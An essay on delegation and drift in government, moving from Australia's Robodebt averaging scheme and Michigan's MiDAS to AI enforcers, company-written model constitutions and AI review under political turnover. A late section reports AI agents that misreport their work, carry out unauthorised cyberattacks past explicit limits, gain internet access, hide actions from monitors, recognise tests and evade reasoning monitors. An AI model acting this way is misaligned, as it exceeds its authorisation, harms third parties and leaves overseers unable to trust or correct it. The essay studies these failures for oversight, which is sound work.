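Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, began with pilots in 2015 and moved online in 2016. After a change of government, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it. In its overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commission explains how the scheme worked.

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depends on what they earned in each fortnight. Employers told the tax office how much they had paid someone over a longer period, often the whole financial year. Robodebt's software divided this amount evenly among the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had declared.

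Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She correctly declares no income for those fortnights. The software divides $26,000 by 26 and assigns $1,000 to each fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 each time she claimed.

Under a simplified version of the benefit's rules, the payment is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A fortnightly income of $1,000 would reduce it to $50, so the software would calculate an overpayment of $450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total. The scheme could add a 10 percent penalty, bringing the demand to $6,435, even though she owes nothing under the Act.

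If her employer had reported the exact dates of her job, the software would have assigned all the income to the first half of the year and found no overpayment. Averaging over the whole year is also accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people who claim benefits for part of a year often have irregular earnings, so the fixed rule was unsuitable for many of the cases it was supposed to decide.

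Averaging also conflicted with decades of legislation. Peter Whiteford of the Australian National University said in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage part-time and casual work. Robodebt threatened people with debts for doing such work.

### A reversed burden of proof

The government had compared tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt. Officials treated a mismatch as a reason to review a file, and they reviewed about 20,000 a year. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact payments. Robodebt's planners wanted to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with minimal human involvement.

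They did this largely by moving the burden of proof from the welfare agency to the recipients, a shift described in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Someone who received a letter had to disprove the employer's figure or accept a debt based on the average. As in the earlier example of products that nobody had tested, whoever bore the burden of proof lost whenever the evidence was missing.

The department often lacked evidence of people's income. It asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some letters went to old addresses. The planners left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Only about 40 percent of people had made contact during the 2015 pilots, so the department had reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases. By late January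 2017 the department had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 percent of those the online system had dealt with.

### Who chose averaging and who objected

Employees of the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, devised the scheme in late 2014. The government wanted budget savings and tougher enforcement of welfare rules. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, asked its own lawyers, who warned that averaging might not be consistent with the Act.

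In February 2015 a memo told the two responsible ministers that the plan would need new legislation. One of them, Scott Morrison, agreed that the departments should develop it further and work on the necessary legal changes. By 3 March the proposal for the cabinet said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that the way the department assessed income would stay the same. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

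More warnings followed once the scheme was running:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service told the minister that averaging produced wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme |
| Various dates | Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt | The department corrected those cases and kept averaging |
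| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said the law did not permit averaging | The government never asked for a final version or acted on the draft |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no legal basis for averaging in a case before the Federal Court | The department recalculated that debt and sought more advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General said that an average could not prove a debt without other evidence | The government stopped relying on averages alone in November |

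The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, investigated the scheme in 2017. Social Services first gave him only a new opinion from one of its lawyers, which accepted averaging "as a last resort". When he pressed for earlier advice, officials supplied the 2014 warning and said that Human Services had since changed the process to deal with it. According to the Royal Commission, that claim was untrue. The Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years. An outside monitor who depends on the agency for information can therefore make a departure from the law harder to reverse.

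The tribunal rulings should have worked as fire alarms, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so people with the same kind of debt had no easy way to learn that others had won. The department could avoid a general ruling by conceding individual cases, much as it tried to do in the Federal Court in 2019.

The Royal Commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either of them for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond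 reasonable doubt.

The anti-corruption body found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had led Human Services. InQueensland's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns* (2023) reported that the Royal Commission had concluded that Campbell knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. The body had to apply a legal definition of corruption, so its decision does not mean the four had no responsibility for the scheme.

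The government had expected the package of measures including Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. It settled a class action in 2020 for a further $112 million, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation.

### Whether the software drifted

Robodebt's software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Even without these faults, it would have produced the false debt in the $26,000 example, because it applied the averaging rule as its designers intended and that rule departed from the Act.

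This was only partly bureaucratic drift. Officials invented the scheme, and some hid its legal problems, but they were trying to deliver savings that ministers wanted. To that extent it was closer to coalitional drift, because a government elected in 2013 wanted a harsher policy than the one in a 1991 statute. The government avoided a parliamentary vote on the new rule by putting it into software. The Royal Commission noted that legislation to permit averaging would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively, and would certainly have met opposition in parliament.

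Human caseworkers might have prevented some of the damage, because an official who had to telephone an employer would have seen that many debts were wrong. But they would not have helped if they had instructions to average the tax data. A manual version of the scheme in 2015 also used that data to raise debts when people did not respond. Automation let the government apply the rule to far more people. At its peak the system sent 20,000 notices a week, while officials used to review that many files in a year.

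### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment insurance. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, software that searched for fraud by comparing claims with employers' quarterly wage reports. The software could spread a quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost her job, it assigned her $500 a week for the whole quarter, including the eight weeks when she had truthfully reported no income.

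The software sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that she no longer used. If she didn't answer within ten days, the software could record a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case. The agency could then demand that she repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times their amount.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone and found that 20,965 (93 percent) did not involve fraud. A further review found that about 44 percent of the findings in cases where an official had played some part were also wrong. Human involvement may have reduced errors, but the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways. An error rate of 44 percent is still very high, and it fits Groothuis and Svensson's finding that officials rely too heavily on software that does part of their work.

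Michigan's rule was further from the law than Robodebt's in one respect. Under Robodebt, the government claimed that people owed money, but a fraud finding in Michigan also required that the person had intended to deceive. A missing reply to a questionnaire is very weak evidence of intent. Here too the software mostly followed its instructions, and the departure from the law came from the people who decided that a missing reply was enough to find fraud.

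### Letting outsiders see the rules

Bovens and Zouridis proposed remedies for this problem in 2002. They wanted parliaments to check how agencies translate laws into software, and wanted agencies to publish their decision trees online. They also suggested that people whose circumstances did not fit the program should be able to ask for a member of staff to assess their case.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made similar recommendations 21 years later. It said agencies that automate decisions should explain the process in plain language, offer a clear route to review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended that a public body monitor and audit automated decisions, and that cabinet proposals include any legal advice on whether new legislation is needed.

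Published rules would make fire-alarm oversight more reliable, and an audit body would provide police-patrol oversight. Either might have exposed averaging before the first letter went out, because anyone who knew the Act could have seen that the method conflicted with it. But publicity alone would probably not have ended Robodebt. Critics had explained the problem by the end of 2016, and the department kept averaging for almost three more years. It stopped only when two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court and the government's most senior legal adviser said the government could not defend the method.

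### Government use of AI in 2025 and 2026

MiDAS and Robodebt applied rules that people had written. Governments now also use AI models that learn from examples and can interpret ordinary language. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) points out that a few companies increasingly supply general-purpose models. Some of the discretion that Bovens and Zouridis found among an agency's own designers may therefore pass to a supplier outside the government.

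American federal policy leaves agencies to do much of the checking of their own AI systems. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. This includes systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, arrange human oversight and give people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in some circumstances.

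In June 2025 Medicare's administrators announced a trial in six states, to begin in January 2026, in which private companies would use AI to help decide, case by case, whether certain treatments qualified for payment. Licensed clinicians would have to make any decision to refuse. But the companies would also receive a share of the money that Medicare saved, which gives them a reason to hire clinicians who agree with the software's refusals.

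Agencies have also begun to consider using AI to write rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Gemini, Google's AI model. A draft rule usually gets more outside review than a decision about one patient, because it has to go through notice and comment. But if officials also use AI to summarise the comments and write the replies, they may know less about the objections than the procedure is meant to ensure.

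Schmitz and Bryson argue that the use of AI need not prevent people from being held responsible for decisions. When nobody is responsible, they blame choices about how to design the software and the institution around it. They recommend that agencies keep clear lines of human responsibility and make sure the staff who use a system can verify its work. Robodebt supports their argument, since investigators could identify who had proposed averaging and who had misled whom. But this took a royal commission with the power to demand documents, and the scheme had already ended.

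Schmitz and Bryson also worry about losing the variety of officials' judgements. When many people apply a law, some will question an instruction or report misconduct. A single system used everywhere could remove this resistance. A coalition that fears rebellious officials might welcome this, but it would also lose the people most likely to object when a later government departs from the statute.

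### Why people feel they lose control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, treated AI as an agent in the principal-agent sense and asked how citizens react when governments delegate to it. They expected citizens to worry that outsiders may be unable to understand the AI's decisions, that the government may become unable to manage without it, and that people may have no effective way to challenge it.

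An online survey experiment in the United Kingdom tested this, using answers from 1,198 people. Each person read three descriptions of government work, one about tax, one about welfare benefits and one about bail, and saw a randomly chosen version of each. There were five versions. One described human officials, and another described AI that worked faster and more cheaply. The other three described the same benefits of AI, then each added one of the three problems.

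The version with only benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 compared with the human version, but it also raised people's sense of lost control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. The three versions with problems raised that sense much more, from an average of 4.14 after the human version to between 5.36 and 5.43, and lowered trust below its level in the human version. Between 65.6 and 70.5 percent of people who read about a problem wanted the government to use less AI.

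Readers were assigned versions at random, so the descriptions probably caused these differences. It is less clear how much of the effect came from AI. The human version mentions delays and careless mistakes, which may explain why fast AI raised trust. The versions with problems describe failures that have already happened. In one, the tax office has dismissed so many experts that it can't find the cause of its errors. In another, people who object to a tax assessment first get a review by the same AI. Readers might have reacted almost as badly to human officials who behaved this way, but the experiment didn't test this.

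The wording may also have enlarged the effect. One of the two questions about control asked whether "anonymous forces" made decisions that affected people's lives, and the tax description about challenging decisions had just mentioned an "anonymous machine". Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios were hypothetical and that their volunteers were not a random sample.

The three problems still describe much of what went wrong with Robodebt. People who received debt notices got no explanation of the calculation, and successful tribunal appeals did not change how the department treated anyone else. Dependence was less of a problem, since the department hired many temporary staff when the online system failed. But the survey measured how much control citizens feel they have, which can differ from how closely an agency follows a statute. Software that applied the Social Security Act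 perfectly might still make people feel powerless, and many Australians who had never received a Robodebt letter probably did not know the government was breaking the law.

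## Whether fixed rules in AI enforcers extend the same strategy

Robodebt still depended on officials to devise and defend the averaging rule. An *AI enforcer*, an AI system with authority to apply and enforce an institution's rules in place of human officials, could take over most of this work. Its designers might also try *hard-coding*, or fixing rules in software or in an AI model's training so that no official who applies them can depart from them.

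A coalition that could hard-code its bargain into an AI enforcer would seem to escape both kinds of drift, because the enforcer would have no aims of its own and a later government would have no officials to intimidate or replace. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast wanted controls that keep working when legislators are busy with other things, and hard-coding appears to apply the same idea without a human agent.

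### An institution that lasts for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would allow people to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and possibly trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The goal might be a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a religion, or a rule that future decisions must be democratic. They say little about whether anyone will build such an institution.

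The institution has to preserve a specification of its goal, act on it faithfully, and stop anyone from disrupting it. Preservation is the easiest part, because computers can compare copies of a file and repair the damaged ones. If each copy of a rule has a 1 percent chance of damage in a given year, the chance that a majority are damaged in the same year is about 3 in 10,000 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. These figures assume independent faults, so the institution would have to keep its copies far apart.

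A perfectly preserved text can still leave questions open. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. They therefore suggest storing minds as well as texts, perhaps as digital emulations of the founders' brains or as AI systems that had discussed a wide variety of difficult cases with the founders. When a new dilemma came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of the stored mind and ask for a ruling, an option the New Dealers who relied on Roosevelt's judges did not have.

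Faithful execution requires *alignment*, getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intended. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, but they think a lasting institution needs only a fairly easy version. The AI wouldn't have to be more capable than humans. It could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban its competitors. And the founders might accept an AI that shared most of their values if the alternative was to hand power to many generations of people who might share fewer.

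An AI system that starts out aligned could still change as it learns. The institution could limit this by often resetting its systems to a state it had already tested. If a task took too long for frequent resets, as research might, copies that had learned less about the subject could approve each new design before anyone used it. On important questions, the institution could give many copies slightly different information and follow the majority. These measures are police-patrol oversight on a scale no legislature could afford with human inspectors.

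Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power, for example because most of the world's major powers agreed to create it. It could then prevent disruption by watching the population closely enough to stop anyone from building a rival. They think only a few things could still end the institution, such as contact with an alien civilisation or the exhaustion of usable resources.

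They are more confident about preservation and disruption than about faithful execution. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could give up growth and new technology if it had to. They put the probability that stability is feasible for a trillion years at 20 percent or more.

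### How much of the work the assumptions do

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that groups that disagree could design AI systems to embody a compromise between them, then give those systems enough power to enforce it. None of the groups would have to trust the others to keep their word. This closely resembles the theory of the enacting coalition, in which McCubbins and colleagues saw an agency's structure and procedures as a similar agreement.

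An American coalition, however, leaves its opponents with votes, courts and a chance to win the next election. The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* has no opponents strong enough to challenge it. If military dominance prevents later politicians from changing the policy, then the AI's fixed rules do much less to control coalitional drift than they first appear to. Even if a benefits agency in an ordinary democracy stored its rules perfectly and ran an AI that followed them perfectly, the next government could still cut the agency's budget, buy a different system or switch the AI off.

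Another difficulty is that the concepts in a goal can change while its wording stays the same, so storing the wording perfectly doesn't help. A law that protects "employees" may be clear when it passes but unclear fifty years later, if most people then work through arrangements that nobody had thought of. Finnveden and colleagues consider this problem especially hard because an AI understands its goal through its other concepts.

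The institution also has to tell drift from learning. Finnveden and colleagues offer three signs of drift:

- The AI's conclusion plainly contradicts what the founders said.
- An earlier copy, which knows less, hears a fair summary of the conclusion and is confident that it breaks a rule the founders never wanted broken.
- The conclusion depends on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the AI heard the arguments.

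The least convincing test is the one that has an earlier copy of the AI review its successor's conclusions. The earlier copy may reject a conclusion because the successor has gone wrong, or because the earlier copy knows less and hasn't understood the evidence that changed the successor's mind. An institution that feared drift could always side with the earlier copy, but it would learn very little.

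At the extreme, Finnveden and colleagues write, a sufficiently cautious institution could refuse to consider troublesome arguments, stop philosophical inquiry, and finally halt technological progress so that no new dilemmas arose. A fixed rule has greater drawbacks when circumstances vary more, so the institution would keep its policy stable by preventing changes in the world. Finnveden and colleagues add that if careful reflection led everyone to similar values, only institutions that refused to reflect could keep different ones.

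They don't recommend any of this. They warn that an institution which locked in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, and that constantly resetting and testing AI systems could seriously wrong those systems if they have moral status. They see more merit in an institution that resists every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting. But a coalition that lets votes change its policy has accepted coalitional drift, at least through voting.

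### A text, a set of interests, or the founders' judgement

A coalition that wants to use an AI enforcer must decide what to hard-code in it, such as a fixed text, the relative weights of different interests, or an instruction to do what the founders would have wanted.

Suppose farmers and anglers pass a law about a dam, and an AI enforcer decides each year what share of the river the dam must release for the fish. The farmers want 20 percent and the anglers 60. The farmers are stronger, and the two sides agree on 30 percent.

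A fixed text extends the strategy of the detailed statute. It requires the AI to release 30 percent, and anyone with a gauge can check that it does. But if the AI discovers that the fish need far more water in spring and hardly any in autumn, it can't act on that. Vague words also still need interpretation. If the law requires releasing 30 percent of "the river", somebody has to decide whether that includes water the farmers pump out upstream.

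An AI that weighs named interests extends deck-stacking. Suppose the law gives farmers three times the weight of anglers and tells the AI to choose the weighted average of what they want. The AI first sets the release at 30 percent. In a wet year the farmers would be happy with 40 percent, so the AI raises the release to 45 percent without a new law. Unlike a human official, it will never leave to work for an irrigation company. McCubbins and colleagues expected well-designed procedures to create this kind of autopilot.

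But the anglers now have a reason to exaggerate. If they claim to want 100 percent, the AI will release 40 percent instead of 30 in an ordinary year. The coalition now has to worry about what the interest groups are hiding rather than what its officials are hiding. The AI could check the anglers' claims against data on the fish, but only if the coalition lets it overrule what a group says about its own interests. Somebody must also decide who speaks for each group. The weights stay at three to one even if anglers come to outnumber farmers.

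An AI designed to estimate what the founders would have wanted extends mirroring. It can respond to new facts and to questions that nobody in the coalition thought of. Its main weakness is that the members of a coalition want different things, and what they agree on can depend on the existing policy. In the earlier spatial example, the House, the Senate and the president enacted a policy at 5 when the existing policy was at 12, but would have settled somewhere between 6 and 8 if it had been at 10.

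An AI could therefore predict each founder's views perfectly and still not know what they would have agreed on. It would have to assume a starting point and decide who makes the final offer, and these choices could change the answer by several units. If the founders used a vague phrase to hide a disagreement, as Asimow suspects coalitions sometimes do, they never reached a bargain on that point, and the AI would have to invent one.

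| | Fixed text | Weighing named interests | Asking what the founders would have wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent aims | Matter little if the AI is aligned, except where the text is vague | The groups still pursue their own aims through the AI | The AI may misjudge the founders, who also disagreed with one another |
| Hidden information | The AI can't act on what it learns | Groups can exaggerate their needs | Whoever briefs the AI can choose which facts it hears |
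| Monitoring cost | Low, because outsiders can compare decisions with the text | Moderate, because they must also check the groups' claims | High, because no record shows what the founders would have said |
| Coalitional drift | A later government can amend or reinterpret the text | It can change the weights, or who speaks for a group | It can change the AI's model of the founders, perhaps without anyone noticing |

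The designs that adapt best are also the hardest to check, so the ranking in the 1989 article by McCubbins and colleagues still seems right for AI enforcers. A coalition should write down the outcome it wants if it can state it, and rely on weights or imagined founders only if it can't.

### Constitutions that companies write

AI companies already write documents that resemble these designs. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) describes long texts that set out the values and behaviour a company wants from its models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a separate document of this kind that they also use in training. Anthropic's is called Claude's Constitution, after its Claude models, and OpenAI's is called the Model Spec.

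These documents are ex ante controls because the company writes them before the model acts. Developers use them to generate training examples, decide which behaviour to reward, and score the results. The documents are mostly meant to shape the model's character, not to check each answer. Using them is more like recruiting biologists to a dam-licensing agency, which Spence's findings favour, than requiring an extra study. Anthropic reports that training on its constitution improved alignment and that the improvement survived later training. This is a company's account of its own product, and it doesn't show how often the model departs from the text.

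The two documents differ in style and content:

| | Claude's Constitution | Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Explains values and the reasons for them | Pairs principles with examples of good and bad answers, much like case law |
| Whistleblowing | Allows independent action if the evidence is overwhelming and the stakes are extremely high | Forbids it |
| White lies | Almost never allowed | Sometimes allowed |
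| Conflict with the document itself | Considers that the model might find part of the document unethical | Tells the model to follow the document |

The rule on whistleblowing could matter a great deal in an AI enforcer. If a model handled welfare debts and a new government told it to use a method the statute forbids, a ban on reporting misconduct would leave refusal as its only way to protect the statute. A model allowed to act on its own judgement could alert someone, but it could also be wrong about the law and obstruct a legitimate policy. Human civil servants pose the same problem, as the dispute over reclassifying them showed.

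Company employees write most of the text, although they consult some outsiders. The public doesn't vote on it, and no independent court settles disputes about its meaning. A legislature that relied on such a model would therefore add another agent to the chain. The legislature instructs the agency, the agency buys a model from a company, and the company's staff decide what the model learns. Delegation causes problems when an agent has different goals from its principal and better information. The company may care about lawsuits, costs and its other customers, and it knows far more about the model than the agency does.

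The company can also change the model without any change in the law. Suppose an agency spends a year testing a model on past cases, and the company then replaces it with a new version. The rules are the same, but the new model may apply them differently or follow them less reliably, which would be bureaucratic drift even though no official was to blame.

Whoever can amend a model's constitution becomes a principal. McMullan and Frazier expect politicians to try, because constitutions are written in ordinary English and one edit can affect everything a later model does. An executive order against "woke AI" has already led to federal purchasing rules, a bill in Congress, and a bill that passed the Iowa House. McMullan and Frazier argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech would block many direct attempts to dictate a constitution's values, since the document expresses its writers'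 views. They think the government would have more success regulating conduct or requiring that the constitution be published.

The government can refuse to buy a model whose constitution it dislikes. Because the executive branch does the buying, a sitting president has considerable influence over any AI enforcer that federal agencies use. A president could change how agencies apply hundreds of old statutes by asking suppliers for a model with different priorities, without a vote in Congress on any of those statutes. Congress could write its own conditions into procurement law, but the coalitions behind those statutes mostly left no instructions about AI suppliers. Hard-coding rules would then make coalitional drift easier, since the president would need to replace only one model instead of thousands of officials.

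### Whether current models stay within their authority

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to do complex tasks with little human help. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also acted without asking users for permission, and at times tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

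Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports an interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness". GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but worse at respecting its limits. In the language of delegation, laziness is slack and exceeding the scope is drift. OpenAI had reduced slack but ended up with more drift, much as a manager might by rewarding inspectors for every violation they find. Slack and drift evidently still need to be treated as separate problems when the agent is software.

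The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI did release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised cyberattacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In some tests it continued after being told explicitly that any target not on a list was off limits. Sometimes it acknowledged in its written reasoning that an action was out of scope, but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nothing explicitly forbade it. This resembles the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's narrow reading of its duties, although the Commission could claim its reading was lawful.

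The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. But some failures have happened outside simulations. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had paused training of its most capable models in September, after one gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October with access to the internet blocked. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

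OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's safety report, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

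That last pair of findings matters for the argument in *AGI and Lock-in*, which relies heavily on testing. Finnveden and colleagues reason that if the testers are at least as capable as the AI they are testing, they can design situations that the AI can't distinguish from real ones. A model that recognises tests could behave well only during them, like a nominee who promises vigorous enforcement at her confirmation hearing. Testers can run many copies of a model through many tests, which they can't do with a person, but this won't help if every copy recognises the tests.

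These incidents are poor evidence about what AI will be capable of in a century and imperfect evidence about AI enforcers today. The models were general-purpose agents working on open-ended tasks, often with tools that let them reach other computers. A model that can only approve or reject a benefit claim has far fewer ways to exceed its authority. The reports also omit how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before its release, which counts in favour of testing.

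Developers may also improve how well models respect their limits. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI trained the model, released in November, to attack only the targets that a security researcher has authorised. But the release doesn't show that the training worked. For now, a legislature would be unwise to assume that an AI agent will obey a limit merely because the limit is clear and the model has understood it.

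### Treating AI systems like agencies

If AI enforcers can drift, legislatures will need ways to control them. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests borrowing from administrative law. He considers tasks in the governance of AI itself, such as deciding how much testing a new model needs. Because AI systems, like agencies, may know more than their supervisors and have different goals, he recommends limited delegation, controlled by procedures and review.

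American law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and to be very explicit when it delegates a question of great importance. Caputo would apply similar limits to AI, and might reserve decisions such as the military use of autonomous AI for humans or for AI under close human supervision. For more technical questions, an AI could research and propose an answer, and an accountable person would decide whether to accept it. For example, an AI company might let an AI decide where to send its safety testers, but require an explanation for each decision and a person's approval for any large change.

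Caputo also wants AI systems to give reasons and respond to public comments. Courts review agencies this way without being experts in pesticides or car safety, because a judge can see that an agency ignored important evidence even if she can't tell what the right answer was. AI might be easier to supervise than officials, because researchers can study a model's internal workings and the reasoning it writes before it answers, while nobody can read an official's mind.

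This advantage depends on the written reasoning accurately reflecting what the model does, and the results for GPT-6.2 Astra are a reason for caution. Another problem is that an AI could produce a long record in minutes, with a polished reply to every comment. Legislators can learn something from how much a human agency spends on a rule, but they would learn almost nothing from the length of an AI's record. An AI that developers had trained to satisfy reviewers might also put too much effort into the work that reviewers can see, like the agency in Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model.

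Caputo describes his analysis as preliminary, and he doesn't test any of these controls on an AI system. His proposals would bring back human discretion. The person who accepts or rejects the AI's recommendation could have her own aims, or approve everything without reading it. A coalition that adopts these safeguards gets some protection against a misaligned AI, but also accepts some of the bureaucratic drift that hard-coding was supposed to remove.

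### What a hostile successor inherits

The records and stable criteria that make an AI system easy to review may also help a later government abuse it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) develops this argument in a formal model. It builds on McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, but examines what happens when the people in charge of the procedures change.

An AI model's judgement about whether an action is lawful is usually uncertain, so an agency has to convert it into a decision. Suppose a model scores proposed actions from 0 to 100. The agency might approve those above 70, block those below 30 and send the rest to human reviewers. If 10 percent of 100,000 cases fall in the middle, people must review 10,000. If the agency expands to a million cases with the same staff, it can send only 1 percent to people, so it has to narrow the middle band and standardise more decisions.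 Peterson uses the term *alignment surface* for the resulting boundary between what the system passes and what it flags.

A hostile successor can learn where this boundary lies. A president who wants a regulator to harass his opponents while appearing to follow the law could have his staff draft new criteria for choosing whom to investigate, run them through the review system, see what it flags and try again. If each draft has a 1 percent chance of both passing and doing lasting damage, his chance of success is about 10 percent after ten drafts and 63 percent after a hundred. In a bureaucracy staffed by people, he would have to persuade many officials, who interpret the rules differently and might refuse or talk to a journalist.

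In Peterson's model, an autocratic successor can succeed by openly breaking the rules or by finding harmful actions that pass review. If *F*₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds and *p* is the chance that abuse within the rules succeeds, the overall chance that democratic constraints fail is

*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₀)(1 − *p*)

where *p* = 1 − exp(−(*μ*₀ + *ηxs*)). Here *x* is how widely the government uses the system and *s* is how far it has standardised the review. The term *μ*₀ is the vulnerability that would exist anyway, and *η* is smaller when the safeguards are stronger. More standardisation reduces *F*₀, because open violations become easier to spot, but increases *p*, because a trick that works once is more likely to work again. These invented figures show how the two effects can combine:

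| Standardisation of review | Chance that open abuse succeeds | Chance that abuse within the rules succeeds | Chance that either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 percent | 5 percent | 52.5 percent |
| Medium | 20 percent | 18 percent | 34.4 percent |
| High | 15 percent | 30 percent | 40.5 percent |

Some standardisation helps a great deal, but past a certain point more of it makes matters worse. This reversal assumes that each further round of standardisation deters open abuse less than the last, and that the law stays ambiguous enough to exploit. Peterson accepts that precise rules could shrink the ambiguity quickly enough to weaken or remove the effect. For example, a successor has far more room to probe a law that allows investigations of "suspicious" organisations than one that fixes a benefit at $500 a fortnight.

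This complicates McNollgast's view that the Administrative Procedure Act protects policies from later governments. Peterson's successor can search for a harmful policy that satisfies the procedures, and AI makes the search easy. The agencies Potter studied did something similar when they chose comment periods and wrote preambles to suit themselves. They had to learn what would work from occasional rules and lawsuits, but a government with access to an automated reviewer could test hundreds of versions of a policy in a day.

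The argument is plausible, but Peterson doesn't test it against evidence. Recent American history doesn't test it much either, because President Trump weakened the independence of agencies mostly in public and defended his actions in court. A government that can succeed openly has less need for hidden methods. Peterson's mechanism should matter more where courts and legislators would block an open attack, and where agencies rely on AI review for important decisions.

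Peterson distinguishes records that help outsiders detect abuse from stable criteria that help insiders plan it. He would keep the records, and he doesn't conclude that governments should avoid standardising decisions. His safeguards limit how many drafts a political leader can submit for review, separate the people who run the review from those who carry out the policy, and let courts reverse harmful actions quickly. A government would need to put these in place before it expands its use of AI, because once a system handles most of an agency's work, a later government that sees the danger may still find the system too expensive to replace and may repair only part of it.
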